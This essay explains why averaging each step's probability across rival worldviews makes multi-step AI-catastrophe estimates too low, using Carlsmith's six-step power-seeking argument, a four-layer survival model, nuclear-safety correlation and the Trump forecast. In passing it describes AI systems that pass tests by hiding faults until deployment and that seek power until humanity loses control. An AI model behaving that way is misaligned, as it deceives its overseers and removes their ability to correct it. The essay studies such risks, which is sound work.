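# How averaging over rival worldviews makes multi-step AI risk estimates too low

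## Estimating AI risk by multiplying steps

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often try to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. No such catastrophe has happened, so they can't calculate its frequency from past cases. The published estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects something given the evidence, and they vary widely. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In 2023, a panel of sceptical forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%.

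One common way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to split the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The hard part is choosing those probabilities.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the cases in which A happens where B happens too:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

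Multiplying both sides by P(A) turns this into a recipe for the probability that both happen. Applying it again with a third event yields the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A traveller with a connecting flight spends the night at the airport if her first flight lands late (A), she misses the connection (B) and every later flight that evening is full (C). Suppose that over 1,000 such trips, the first flight lands late 300 times. She misses the connection on 150 of those 300 trips, and every later flight is full on 60 of those 150. The three factors are 30%, 50% and 40%, and their product is 6%, which matches the 60 nights at the airport in 1,000 trips.

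The word "given" matters here. Suppose the later flights fill up on only 100 of the 1,000 evenings, or 10%. Using that 10% as the third factor would give 1.5%, a quarter of the right answer, because it treats the evening as an ordinary one. People miss connections disproportionately in storms, when other stranded passengers take the spare seats.

The chain rule holds for any events, however strongly they depend on each other, as long as each factor is the probability of that step given that all earlier steps have happened.

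### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the standard example of the method in AI risk. Joe Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded work on AI safety. It concerns AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and its model of the world accurately represents what would follow from gaining power over people.

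Carlsmith asks whether systems of this kind will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He sets out six premises, each explicitly conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's step probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
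| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

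Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%.

Carlsmith reached most of the six figures by weighing opposing considerations. He put the second step at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for much of what people want from AI. The remaining 20% mainly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead. He put the third step at 40%. He thought it very difficult to build a system whose goals are right in every respect, but a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets. He also expected testing to expose many faults before deployment, and liability and public backlash to discourage recklessness. A system could still pass the tests by concealing its faults until deployment. Carlsmith took that possibility seriously, though he considered it a fairly specific behaviour and did not know how common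 it would be.

Conditioning on the earlier steps clearly raises the estimate for the fourth. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance to failures costing a trillion dollars, which sound remote on their own, because anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 already accepts that companies are probably building hazardous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. He gave the fifth step a lower probability because a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he thought damage on that scale was still far from the end of human control, even if a world in that condition would already look dire.

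He asked readers to hold all this "very lightly". When he used low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of the steps. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

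These figures date from 2021, and AI progress since then has changed the early steps most. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an AI system able to match the staff of an AI laboratory to arrive in 2027, more than forty years before Carlsmith's deadline. On incentives, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that some AI executives openly plan to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and have strong profit motives to succeed. If both steps are taken as certain and the other four figures are unchanged, the product rises to about 10%. But someone who had doubted the first two steps and then saw them come true might have reason to revise the other four as well.

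### Why people break the question up

Carlsmith could have estimated the overall probability directly instead of using six steps. One argument against doing so is that a vivid story makes it easy to overlook how many things have to happen before it comes true. Someone asked whether a border clash will end in a general war may give too high a probability if the war is easy to picture. If they are asked instead whether the fighting will spread, whether the governments will mobilise if it does, and whether mediation will fail after that, they have to consider each point where the escalation could stop. A claim that is true only if all its parts are true is a conjunction, and Carlsmith warned that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, "risks hiding conjunctiveness".

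The other argument for estimating each step is that it helps people find where they disagree. Two people who exchange only their totals, say 5% and 50%, learn little beyond the fact that they differ. Comparing their estimates for each step may show that they agree about incentives but disagree about whether testing would catch a dangerous system, which they can then investigate. Carlsmith gave numbers mainly to make such disagreements productive, and several reviewers of his report responded with their own numbers for the same steps.

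He also saw that the method could go wrong. People may struggle to seriously imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the product. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he did not think this proved much because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

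Carlsmith announced the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Two days later, Rob Bensinger replied there that being 95% sure that power-seeking AI would not cause an existential catastrophe seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". His first guess at the cause was the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave that name to the mistake of listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities to reach a total that is too low.

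### Two worldviews and a reader between them

People seldom answer each of the six questions independently. They bring a worldview, a general picture of how AI and society work, which shapes their answers to many of the steps at once. In the Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a worldview as an interlocking set of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of reading it, methods of prediction, and values. Samuel, who is trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument. But trying to hold both sides' pictures of AI in mind felt to Samuel like looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never as both at once. Some participants describe the dispute in similar terms. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project calls its biggest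 disagreement with those who regard AI as a normal technology "paradigmatic".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong track records. The participants read, argued and summarised each other's arguments well, but neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The researchers linked part of the gap to differences that go well beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent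 ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the project can't show how common either outlook is, but it does show that well-informed people can hold either one and keep it when challenged.

Nora, the first of two invented people in this example, starts from the fate of the large mammals. She expects very capable AI soon, and expects companies to race to build systems that plan and act for themselves, because those will be the most useful. Nobody understands how such systems work well enough to be sure what they will pursue, so she expects dangerous ones to pass their tests. She thinks governments will respond to the first disasters late and badly, and that people will not easily take power back from something cleverer than they are. She gives each of the six steps a probability of 90%.

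Paul gives every step a probability of 10%. He compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but which societies absorbed. He expects the most capable systems to take many decades, and most useful AI until then to be specialised tools. If planning systems do come, he expects engineers to find their faults in testing, as they do with aircraft, and regulators and courts to punish firms that cut corners. He thinks a serious failure would alarm everyone and bring a correction long before humanity lost control.

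Real people are less uniform than this. In the institute's study, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would arrive by 2100, so they hardly differed on a question close to Carlsmith's first step. The sketch exaggerates how far a single worldview determines a person's answers at every step, in order to isolate that effect.

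Now suppose a reader has listened to both and cannot tell who is right. She gives each worldview even odds and turns to the third step, the difficulty of building safe systems. If Nora's picture is right the answer is 90%, and if Paul's is right it is 10%. Weighting the two answers by the odds she gives each picture, she gets

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

If she had given Paul's picture a weight of 70% and Nora's 30%, the same sum would have come to 34%. Either number falls between their two answers and is a reasonable summary of her uncertainty about that one question, taken alone. For the step about trillion-dollar failures, Paul and Nora give the same answers as before, and she writes down 50% again. By the end of the list she has written 50% six times.

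Carlsmith did not say he reached his figures this way, and an estimate of 40% or 65% can come from weighing detailed considerations about a single step. But anyone who takes both camps seriously is likely to end up with middling numbers like these, which the method then multiplies. Six factors of 50% multiply to about 1.6%. Nora and Paul would each reject all six factors, and the reader adopted them only because she does not know which of the two to believe. Is it legitimate to multiply them?

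## Why a mixture of worldviews makes the steps dependent

Suppose a jar holds several hundred jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and the three possibilities are equally likely. Someone draws 100 beans. How likely is it that all 100 are blue?

Any one bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and the chance that all 100 are blue is also 1/3. If the first bean is blue then the whole jar is blue, so the other 99 draws are certain. In the chain rule, the first factor is 1/3 and every later factor is 1. Using 1/3 for all 100 factors would wrongly treat the draws as independent and give a decimal point followed by 47 zeros and a 2.

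Drawing a blue bean doesn't change what the next one will be. The draws are linked only because the person drawing doesn't know the colour of the jar, which determines every draw.

The reader who listened to Nora and Paul is in a milder version of the same position. She is unsure which of them is right about AI, and the answer affects the probability of all six steps. Her 50% is a fair probability for the first step. For the second, she needs the probability given that the first has happened, and Nora is right in most of the cases where it has. So 50% is too low for the second step, and even further below the correct probability for the steps after that.

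She can avoid the problem by working out each person's total before averaging. Nora's six factors of 90% multiply to 53%, and Paul's six factors of 10% multiply to one in a million. If she thinks Nora and Paul are equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is about 26.6%, seventeen times the 1.6% she got by multiplying six factors of 50%.

Both calculations use a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that several worldviews give, but they take the average at different points. Averaging each step over the worldviews and then multiplying the steps gives the *product of averages* (1.6%). Multiplying the steps within each worldview and then averaging the results gives the *average of products* (26.6%). If exactly one of the worldviews is right, the average of products is correct, because the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under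 each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

### The two-step identity

The gap between the two calculations has an exact size. Take two steps, A and B. Each worldview has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Write *a* for the probability that a worldview gives to step A, and *b* for the probability it gives to step B once A has happened. Inside a single worldview, the probability of both steps is *a* × *b*. Write avg( ) for the weighted average over the worldviews. The two calculations are then

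average of products = avg(*a* × *b*)

product of averages = avg(*a*) × avg(*b*)

The covariance of *a* and *b* measures whether they tend to be high in the same worldviews. To find it, take how far each worldview's *a* lies above or below the average *a*, multiply by how far its *b* lies above or below the average *b*, and average the results:

covariance = avg[ (*a* − avg(*a*)) × (*b* − avg(*b*)) ]

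Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. One is avg(*a* × *b*). Two are each −avg(*a*) × avg(*b*), and the last is +avg(*a*) × avg(*b*), which cancels one of them. What remains is avg(*a* × *b*) − avg(*a*) × avg(*b*), so

average of products = product of averages + covariance

Nora is 40 percentage points above the average on both steps, and Paul is 40 points below it on both. The product of her deviations is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the product of his is (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16. The covariance is the average of these two products, 0.16. Adding 16 points to the product of the averages, 25%, gives 41%, which matches the average of Nora's 81% and Paul's 1%.

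With only two worldviews, of weight *w* and 1 − *w*, the covariance takes a simpler form:

covariance = *w* × (1 − *w*) × (difference on step A) × (difference on step B)

If the two worldviews agree about either step, one of the differences is zero and so is the gap. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project hardly differed on whether very capable AI would arrive by 2100, so using their average probability for that step in the product causes almost no error.

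The identity also explains how steps can be independent within every worldview and still depend on each other for someone who doesn't know which worldview is right. Suppose a gambler picks at random between two identical-looking coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses her pick twice. For either coin, the second toss is independent of the first. Over 1,000 such games, she picks each coin about 500 times. The first toss lands heads in about 450 games with the 90% coin and 50 with the 10% coin, or 500 in all. Both tosses land heads in about 405 games with the 90% coin and 5 with the 10% coin, or 410 in all. So after one head, she should expect another with probability 410/500, or 82%. After a tail, she should expect a head with probability 18%.

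This is positive dependence, which means that each event is more probable if the other happens. The tosses are dependent only for the gambler. Someone who had marked the coins would know which one was being tossed, and would put the second toss at 90% or 10% whatever the result of the first.

### Four layers of safety

A published model of AI risk makes a convenient test, because its inventors worked out totals for several imaginary people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive the development of AI:

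- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as layers of safety in accident researchers' Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, and disaster follows only if every layer fails. Humanity's prospects therefore depend on how reliable each layer is and, as they note, on whether the holes in different layers are independent. They compare this to a game with four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next, and so on, and four tails mean destruction.

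The layers are Carlsmith's method in another form, with "this layer fails" as the step and every probability again conditional on the earlier steps.

The pessimist gives each layer only a 10% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.61%. The moderate optimist gives each layer a 50% chance of working, which makes the chance of destruction 6.25%. The strong optimist gives each layer a 90% chance, which makes it 0.01%. The pessimist's chance of failure is 9 times the strong optimist's for each layer and 6,561 times for all four together.

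Now suppose someone finds the pessimist and the strong optimist equally credible. Cappelen and colleagues would not: they consider the strong optimist's confidence inappropriate, given the difficulties they raise for each layer. But the pair makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Averaging the two totals gives

0.5 × 65.61% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 32.8%

Averaging layer by layer gives each of the four layers a failure probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 6.25%. This is the same as the moderate optimist's estimate and less than a fifth of the correct one.

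However, 6.25% is the right estimate for the moderate optimist, whom Cappelen and colleagues describe as thinking that each layer has an even chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. Someone torn between the two extremes would also give the first layer a 50% chance, but should not use that figure for the other three.

### Reweighting, one layer at a time

The torn person can also reach 32.8% by the chain rule, without ever computing the pessimist's and the optimist's totals. She has to revise her worldview weights after each failure, a process called reweighting. She raises the weight of whichever worldview gave the failure a higher probability and lowers the weight of the other. The formula is Bayes' rule:

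new weight = old weight × (probability that worldview gave the event) / (average probability of the event)

At the start, each worldview has a weight of 0.5, so the first layer fails with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Then she supposes that the first layer has failed. The pessimist thought this very likely and the optimist very unlikely, so the pessimist's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9 and the optimist's falls to 0.1. With these weights, the second layer fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as the gambler's figure after one head.

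If the second layer also fails, the pessimist's weight becomes 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.82, or about 0.988. The third layer then fails with probability 0.89. After a third failure, the optimist has almost no weight left, and the fourth layer fails with a probability of about 0.90.

| Layer | Weight on the pessimist beforehand | Probability that the layer fails | Product so far | Product so far with 50% each time |
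|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| Alignment | 98.8% | 89.0% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Oversight | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% | 6.25% |

The pessimist and the optimist keep their own numbers throughout. Only the weights change, and only hypothetically, because she is working out what she would believe if a layer had failed.

The first layer's failure changes her view the most. It moves the odds between the two worldviews from even to 9 to 1 in the pessimist's favor, and each further failure multiplies them by nine. By the time she considers oversight, she is imagining a world in which AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has held and the systems have hostile goals. The pessimist expected a world like that, while the optimist gave it a chance of one in a thousand. If she found herself in that world, she would have little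 reason to keep giving the two worldviews even odds.

### How large the gap becomes

The error compounds with every extra step. In the table below, the two worldviews still give each step probabilities of 90% and 10% and have equal weight. Only the number of steps changes.

| Number of steps | Average of products | Product of averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 1.6 |
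| 3 | 36.5% | 12.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 32.8% | 6.25% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.1% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 26.6% | 1.6% | 17 |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.1% | 179 |

Each new step halves the product of averages but lowers the average of products by only about a tenth, because after the first few steps nearly all of that average comes from the pessimist, who gives the next step a 90% probability. The ratio of the average of products to the product of averages therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step. Someone who divides an argument into more steps, and still enters 50% for each, can make the product of averages as low as she likes.

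The gap between the average of products and the product of averages also grows with the distance between the worldviews. For two steps and equally weighted worldviews, the gap is the square of each worldview's distance from the average. Views of 60% and 40% are each 10 points from the average, so the gap is 1 percentage point. It is 4 points for views of 70% and 30%, and 16 points for 90% and 10%. With four steps, the product of averages is 6.25% for all three pairs, while the average of products is 7.8%, 12.4% and 32.8% respectively. People who disagree only mildly about each step can therefore average before or after multiplying and get similar results.

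At the extreme, every worldview is certain about everything, as with the jelly beans. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten AI safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, where disaster occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail or none do, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. The correlated case is equivalent to putting 10% weight on a worldview in which every technique fails and 90% on one in which every technique works.

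The relative error is larger than with equal weights when the worried view gets a small weight. Suppose someone gives Cappelen and colleagues' pessimist a weight of 10% and the strong optimist 90%. Her average for each layer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and four such factors multiply to about 0.1%. But the pessimist's total of 65.61%, weighted at 10%, already contributes 6.56%. The true total is 6.57%, more than sixty times the product of averages. A total can never be lower than the weight on a worldview multiplied by that worldview's own total. This gives a quick way to check an estimate, and it shows here that 0.1% is inconsistent with a 10% chance that the pessimist is right.

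The effect doesn't require two opposed camps. Suppose someone believes that a single unknown probability applies to every step and considers all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. Her average for any one step is 50%, and multiplying that average across four steps gives 6.25%. But the average of the fourth power over that range is 1/5, so the probability of all four steps is 20%. Reweighting after each step that happens gives successive probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which also multiply to 1/5. These probabilities follow the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century to predict whether an event that has happened every time so far will happen again.

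### When the product of averages is too low

In all these examples one worldview gives a higher probability to every step. In the simplest general case, each worldview gives all *n* steps the same probability *p*, as Nora and Paul do, so its total is *p* to the power *n*. On a graph this function curves upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. For four steps, the midpoint of the line from the strong optimist's total to the pessimist's is at 32.8%, and the curve directly below it is at 6.25%. In general, if a function curves upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The two are equal only if all the worldviews with any weight give the same *p*.

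Real worldviews give different probabilities to different steps. An inequality named after Pafnuty Chebyshev covers this case if the worldviews can be ordered from least to most worried so that the probability of every step rises or stays level along the order. Of any two worldviews, the more worried one gives step A at least as high a probability as the other does, and the same is true for step B. The difference on A multiplied by the difference on B is therefore never negative. If the two worldviews are drawn at random according to their weights, the average of that product is twice the covariance between the two steps' probabilities, so the covariance cannot be negative. The argument extends to a third step by treating the first two as one combined step, whose probability also rises or stays level along the order.

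Ranking worldviews on a single line from least to most worried is a strong assumption. Two people might disagree about both how fast AI will advance and how well governments will cope, and then it may be unclear who is more worried. Harris's inequality covers many such cases. It requires that the uncertain features be independent, and that changing any one of them never raises the probability of one step while lowering that of another.

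For example, suppose progress may be fast or slow and governments may be weak or strong, with all four combinations equally likely. Step A depends mostly on governments and step B mostly on the speed of progress:

| Combination | Step A | Step B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, weak governments | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Slow progress, weak governments | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Fast progress, strong governments | 40% | 70% | 28% |
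| Slow progress, strong governments | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The two steps rank the middle two rows in opposite orders, so Chebyshev's condition, that both steps rank all the rows the same way, fails. But faster progress and weaker governments each make both steps more likely, so the average of the products (30%) is still higher than the product of the averages (25%).

These conditions guarantee that the product of averages is not too high, but they are not necessary, because for two steps the result depends only on whether the covariance is positive.

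Averaging can also make the estimate too high. Suppose one person expects AI to advance so quickly that dangerous systems are 90% likely to appear, but thinks the shock would make governments act, leaving only a 10% chance of failing to contain the systems. Another expects slow progress, with a 10% chance of dangerous systems, but thinks that if they did emerge gradually, a complacent world would be 90% likely to fail to contain them. Each puts the combined probability at 9%, and so should anyone who is unsure which of them is right. Averaging each step gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. The covariance between the steps is −0.16, so the product of the averages is nearly three times too high.

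Reweighting explains the reversal. Once dangerous systems have appeared, the person who expected them gets more weight, and that person is confident about containment. The probability of the second step therefore falls from 50% to 18%, and the probability of both steps is half of that, or 9%.

When each worldview is more hopeful than the other about some layers, their disagreements mostly cancel. Cappelen and colleagues describe an "alignment fan", who gives the layers failure probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, and a "cultural plateau fan", who gives them 95%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their chances of destruction are 21.6% and 47.9%. The cultural plateau fan is more hopeful about a ban, the second layer, and less hopeful about the other three. With even weights, the average of products is 34.7% and the product of averages is 33.8%, so it hardly matters whether we average or multiply first.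 If the two exchanged their views on a ban, one of them would be more hopeful about every layer. The product of averages would stay at 33.8% and the average of products would rise to 36.8%, so averaging first would still make the estimate only 3 points too low.

### The mirror effect for "at least one"

Some arguments about AI risk list several separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, rather than a chain of steps that must all happen. For these arguments, averaging over worldviews separately for each route makes the total risk estimate too *high*.

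The probability that at least one of several events happens is 1 minus the probability that none of them does. Avoiding catastrophe is a chain in which every part must hold, because each route must fail to cause it. If the same people consider every route dangerous, they also doubt every part of that chain. Averaging the probability of each part before multiplying therefore underestimates the chance that no route leads to catastrophe, which makes the estimate that at least one does too high.

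Suppose a worried person gives each of five routes to catastrophe a 30% chance, a sceptic gives each 1%, and the routes are independent within each worldview. The total chance of catastrophe is then 83% for the worried person and 5% for the sceptic. Weighting these totals equally gives the correct mixture, 44%. Averaging the two people's probabilities for each route first gives 15.5% per route and a total of 57%.

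The four-layer model shows both effects, because humanity survives if at least one layer works and is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone torn between the pessimist and the strong optimist should put the chance of survival at 67.2%. Averaging layer by layer gives 93.75%, which is 26.6 points too high and makes the chance of destruction too low by the same amount.

Averaging each probability separately across worldviews lowers an estimate that rests on many required steps and raises one that rests on many alternative routes. The mistake therefore doesn't always favour the sceptics.

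### The same problem in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers recognised this effect decades ago. To estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged, they list the combinations of component failures that would cause the damage and multiply the probabilities within each combination. *Pitfalls in risk calculations*, a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, describes how this can go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws on that paper in its guidance on handling uncertainty and calls the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation.

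The NRC illustrates it with two motor-operated valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both of them fail to open. Nobody knows the exact failure probability of this type of valve. Engineers estimate it from the records of similar valves and express their uncertainty as a range of possible values, some more likely than others. But both valves are of the same type, so they share whatever the true value is. If it is worse than the engineers' average, it is worse for both. Writing *X* for the unknown probability, the chance that both fail is *X* squared, and

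average of *X*² = (average of *X*)² + variance of *X*

The variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. It is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so this is the two-step identity when both steps have the same probability.

With data from Apostolakis and Kaplan's paper, the average failure probability of a valve is 1.5 in a thousand. Squaring it gives a probability of about 2.3 in a million that both valves fail. The correct average is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high. The shortcut also understates the variance of the result by a factor of about 50, which makes the answer look far more certain than it is.

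For the same reason, analysts can discard dangerous combinations by accident. A full model of a plant contains so many combinations of failures that analysts commonly drop those with a frequency below some threshold, such as one in a billion per year. The NRC warns that if they calculate the frequencies without the correlation, they will drop some combinations that belong above the threshold.

The remedy is to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each worldview, then average the products across worldviews. Engineers do the same in computer simulations of equipment failure, where each run corresponds to one worldview. On each run, they draw a single failure rate for a type of pump, for example, use it for every pump of that type, and multiply the resulting probabilities. They then average the products over all the runs.

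The NRC distinguishes this state-of-knowledge correlation from common-cause failure, where one event disables several components at once, as a flood might disable two pumps in the same room. The correlation comes from the engineers' uncertainty rather than from anything in the plant, and would exist even if the pumps stood in separate buildings and had no influence on each other. Accounting for one doesn't account for the other, so the NRC's guidance calls for both.

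In practice the correction is often small. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reported in 2008 that the correction raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. Most of the many ways a plant can fail don't depend on several components of the same type failing together. But EPRI found that the correction can be significant for accidents in which several valves rupture at once, and that it grows quickly with the number of correlated components and the width of the uncertainty. When two components share a failure rate that engineers know fairly well, combinations of failures that include both can make up about 18% of the total risk before the error from omitting the correction reaches 10%. If the rate is much more uncertain, that limit falls to about 2%.

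A six-step AI risk estimate resembles the valve ruptures much more than the whole plant, because all its steps belong to a single combination and informed people disagree widely about many of them. But the comparison is weaker in another respect. Two valves of the same type share a failure rate because they are the same kind of object, whereas the steps to an AI catastrophe involve different subjects, such as engineering, commercial incentives and politics. A person's doubts about these steps are correlated only to the extent that one worldview shapes them all.

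## The objection: a shared cause runs through the steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Trump led the polls, but Silver thought he still had to get through six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, the same figure the reader torn between Nora and Paul got for an AI catastrophe.

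By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages a 50% chance, which implied only 25%. Yudkowsky used the case in a Facebook post to explain the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable, but objected to the 25% implied once Trump had survived four stages. Matching the market would have taken probabilities of about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and Yudkowsky pointed out how overconfident those would have sounded without a market to back them up.

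A mixture of two pictures of Trump can produce numbers like these. Suppose someone in August 2015 thought Trump was probably a passing celebrity with a 40% chance at each stage, but gave a 20% weight to the idea that he was a formidable campaigner with a 90% chance at each. Her probability for the first stage would be

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

which is the same as Silver's. But each stage Trump passed would raise the weight of the formidable campaigner, and her probabilities for the other five stages would be 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. The six multiply to 11%. The last two multiply to 72%, close to what the market said after four stages. I­nvented numbers can't establish why Trump won, but they show that an even chance at the first stage is compatible with a much higher total than 2%. *How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump*, Silver's own review of the episode, came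 to a similar figure. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as writing there that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) independently found the same weakness. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, they observed that each of the 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to only 34%, yet somebody had to win. They thought the real problem was that the stages depend on each other, both because the qualities that help a candidate win one stage also help with the others and because winning a stage creates momentum. The mixture captures the first source of dependence, where an unknown quality of the candidate affects every stage. Momentum is a causal link, and would exist even if everyone knew exactly how good a campaigner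 Trump was.

But the case is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky chose it after the forecast had gone wrong. Traders also knew how comfortably Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas someone conditioning correctly in August 2015 would have had to average over narrow and comfortable wins, and might have ended up below 74%. And Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, gave a different explanation, that clear signs had long pointed to Trump and Silver went beyond the data. If Wang is right, 50% was too low even for the first stage.

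### Three errors under one name

Yudkowsky's post groups together three separate errors. The first is conditioning too little on the earlier steps. He suspected that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already won the early contests. Yudkowsky added that knowing to condition on earlier steps may not be enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

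A second error is to ignore other routes to the outcome. If an event can happen without one of the listed stages, multiplying the stages' probabilities leaves out some of the event's probability. Arbital notes that Trump's sixth stage turned out to be unnecessary because he had collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

The third is to give every stage a middling probability. Someone who never assigns a stage more than 80% can make any event look improbable by listing enough stages, and Yudkowsky warned that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. He thought this was especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence.

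A mixture of worldviews explains the first error well, because the conditioning that people omit is the increase in Nora's weight after each step. But the mixture is unrelated to missing routes. Even the average of products leaves out any catastrophe that bypasses one of the listed steps. The remedy is to estimate the probability of the other routes and add it, as Carlsmith did when he allowed a percentage point or two for them.

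A middling number such as 50% can come from being torn between Nora's and Paul's worldviews, or from fear of sounding overconfident. That fear can affect someone who has only one worldview. Suppose she believes each of six steps has a 95% chance but writes 80% to be safe. Her estimate for all six falls from 74% to 26%. She has no rival worldviews to average over, so multiplying before averaging would not fix it. Caution about extreme numbers lowers the product only when the true step probabilities are high, and it can also make an estimate too high. If Paul wrote 30% at each step instead of the 10% he believes, his estimate for all six would rise from one in a million to about 0.07%.

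Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post answered that conditioning is harder than it sounds. Kaufman had put the chance that the freezing and storage would go well at only about 3%. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and carry them through some thirty separate estimates.

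### Soares's criticism of Carlsmith

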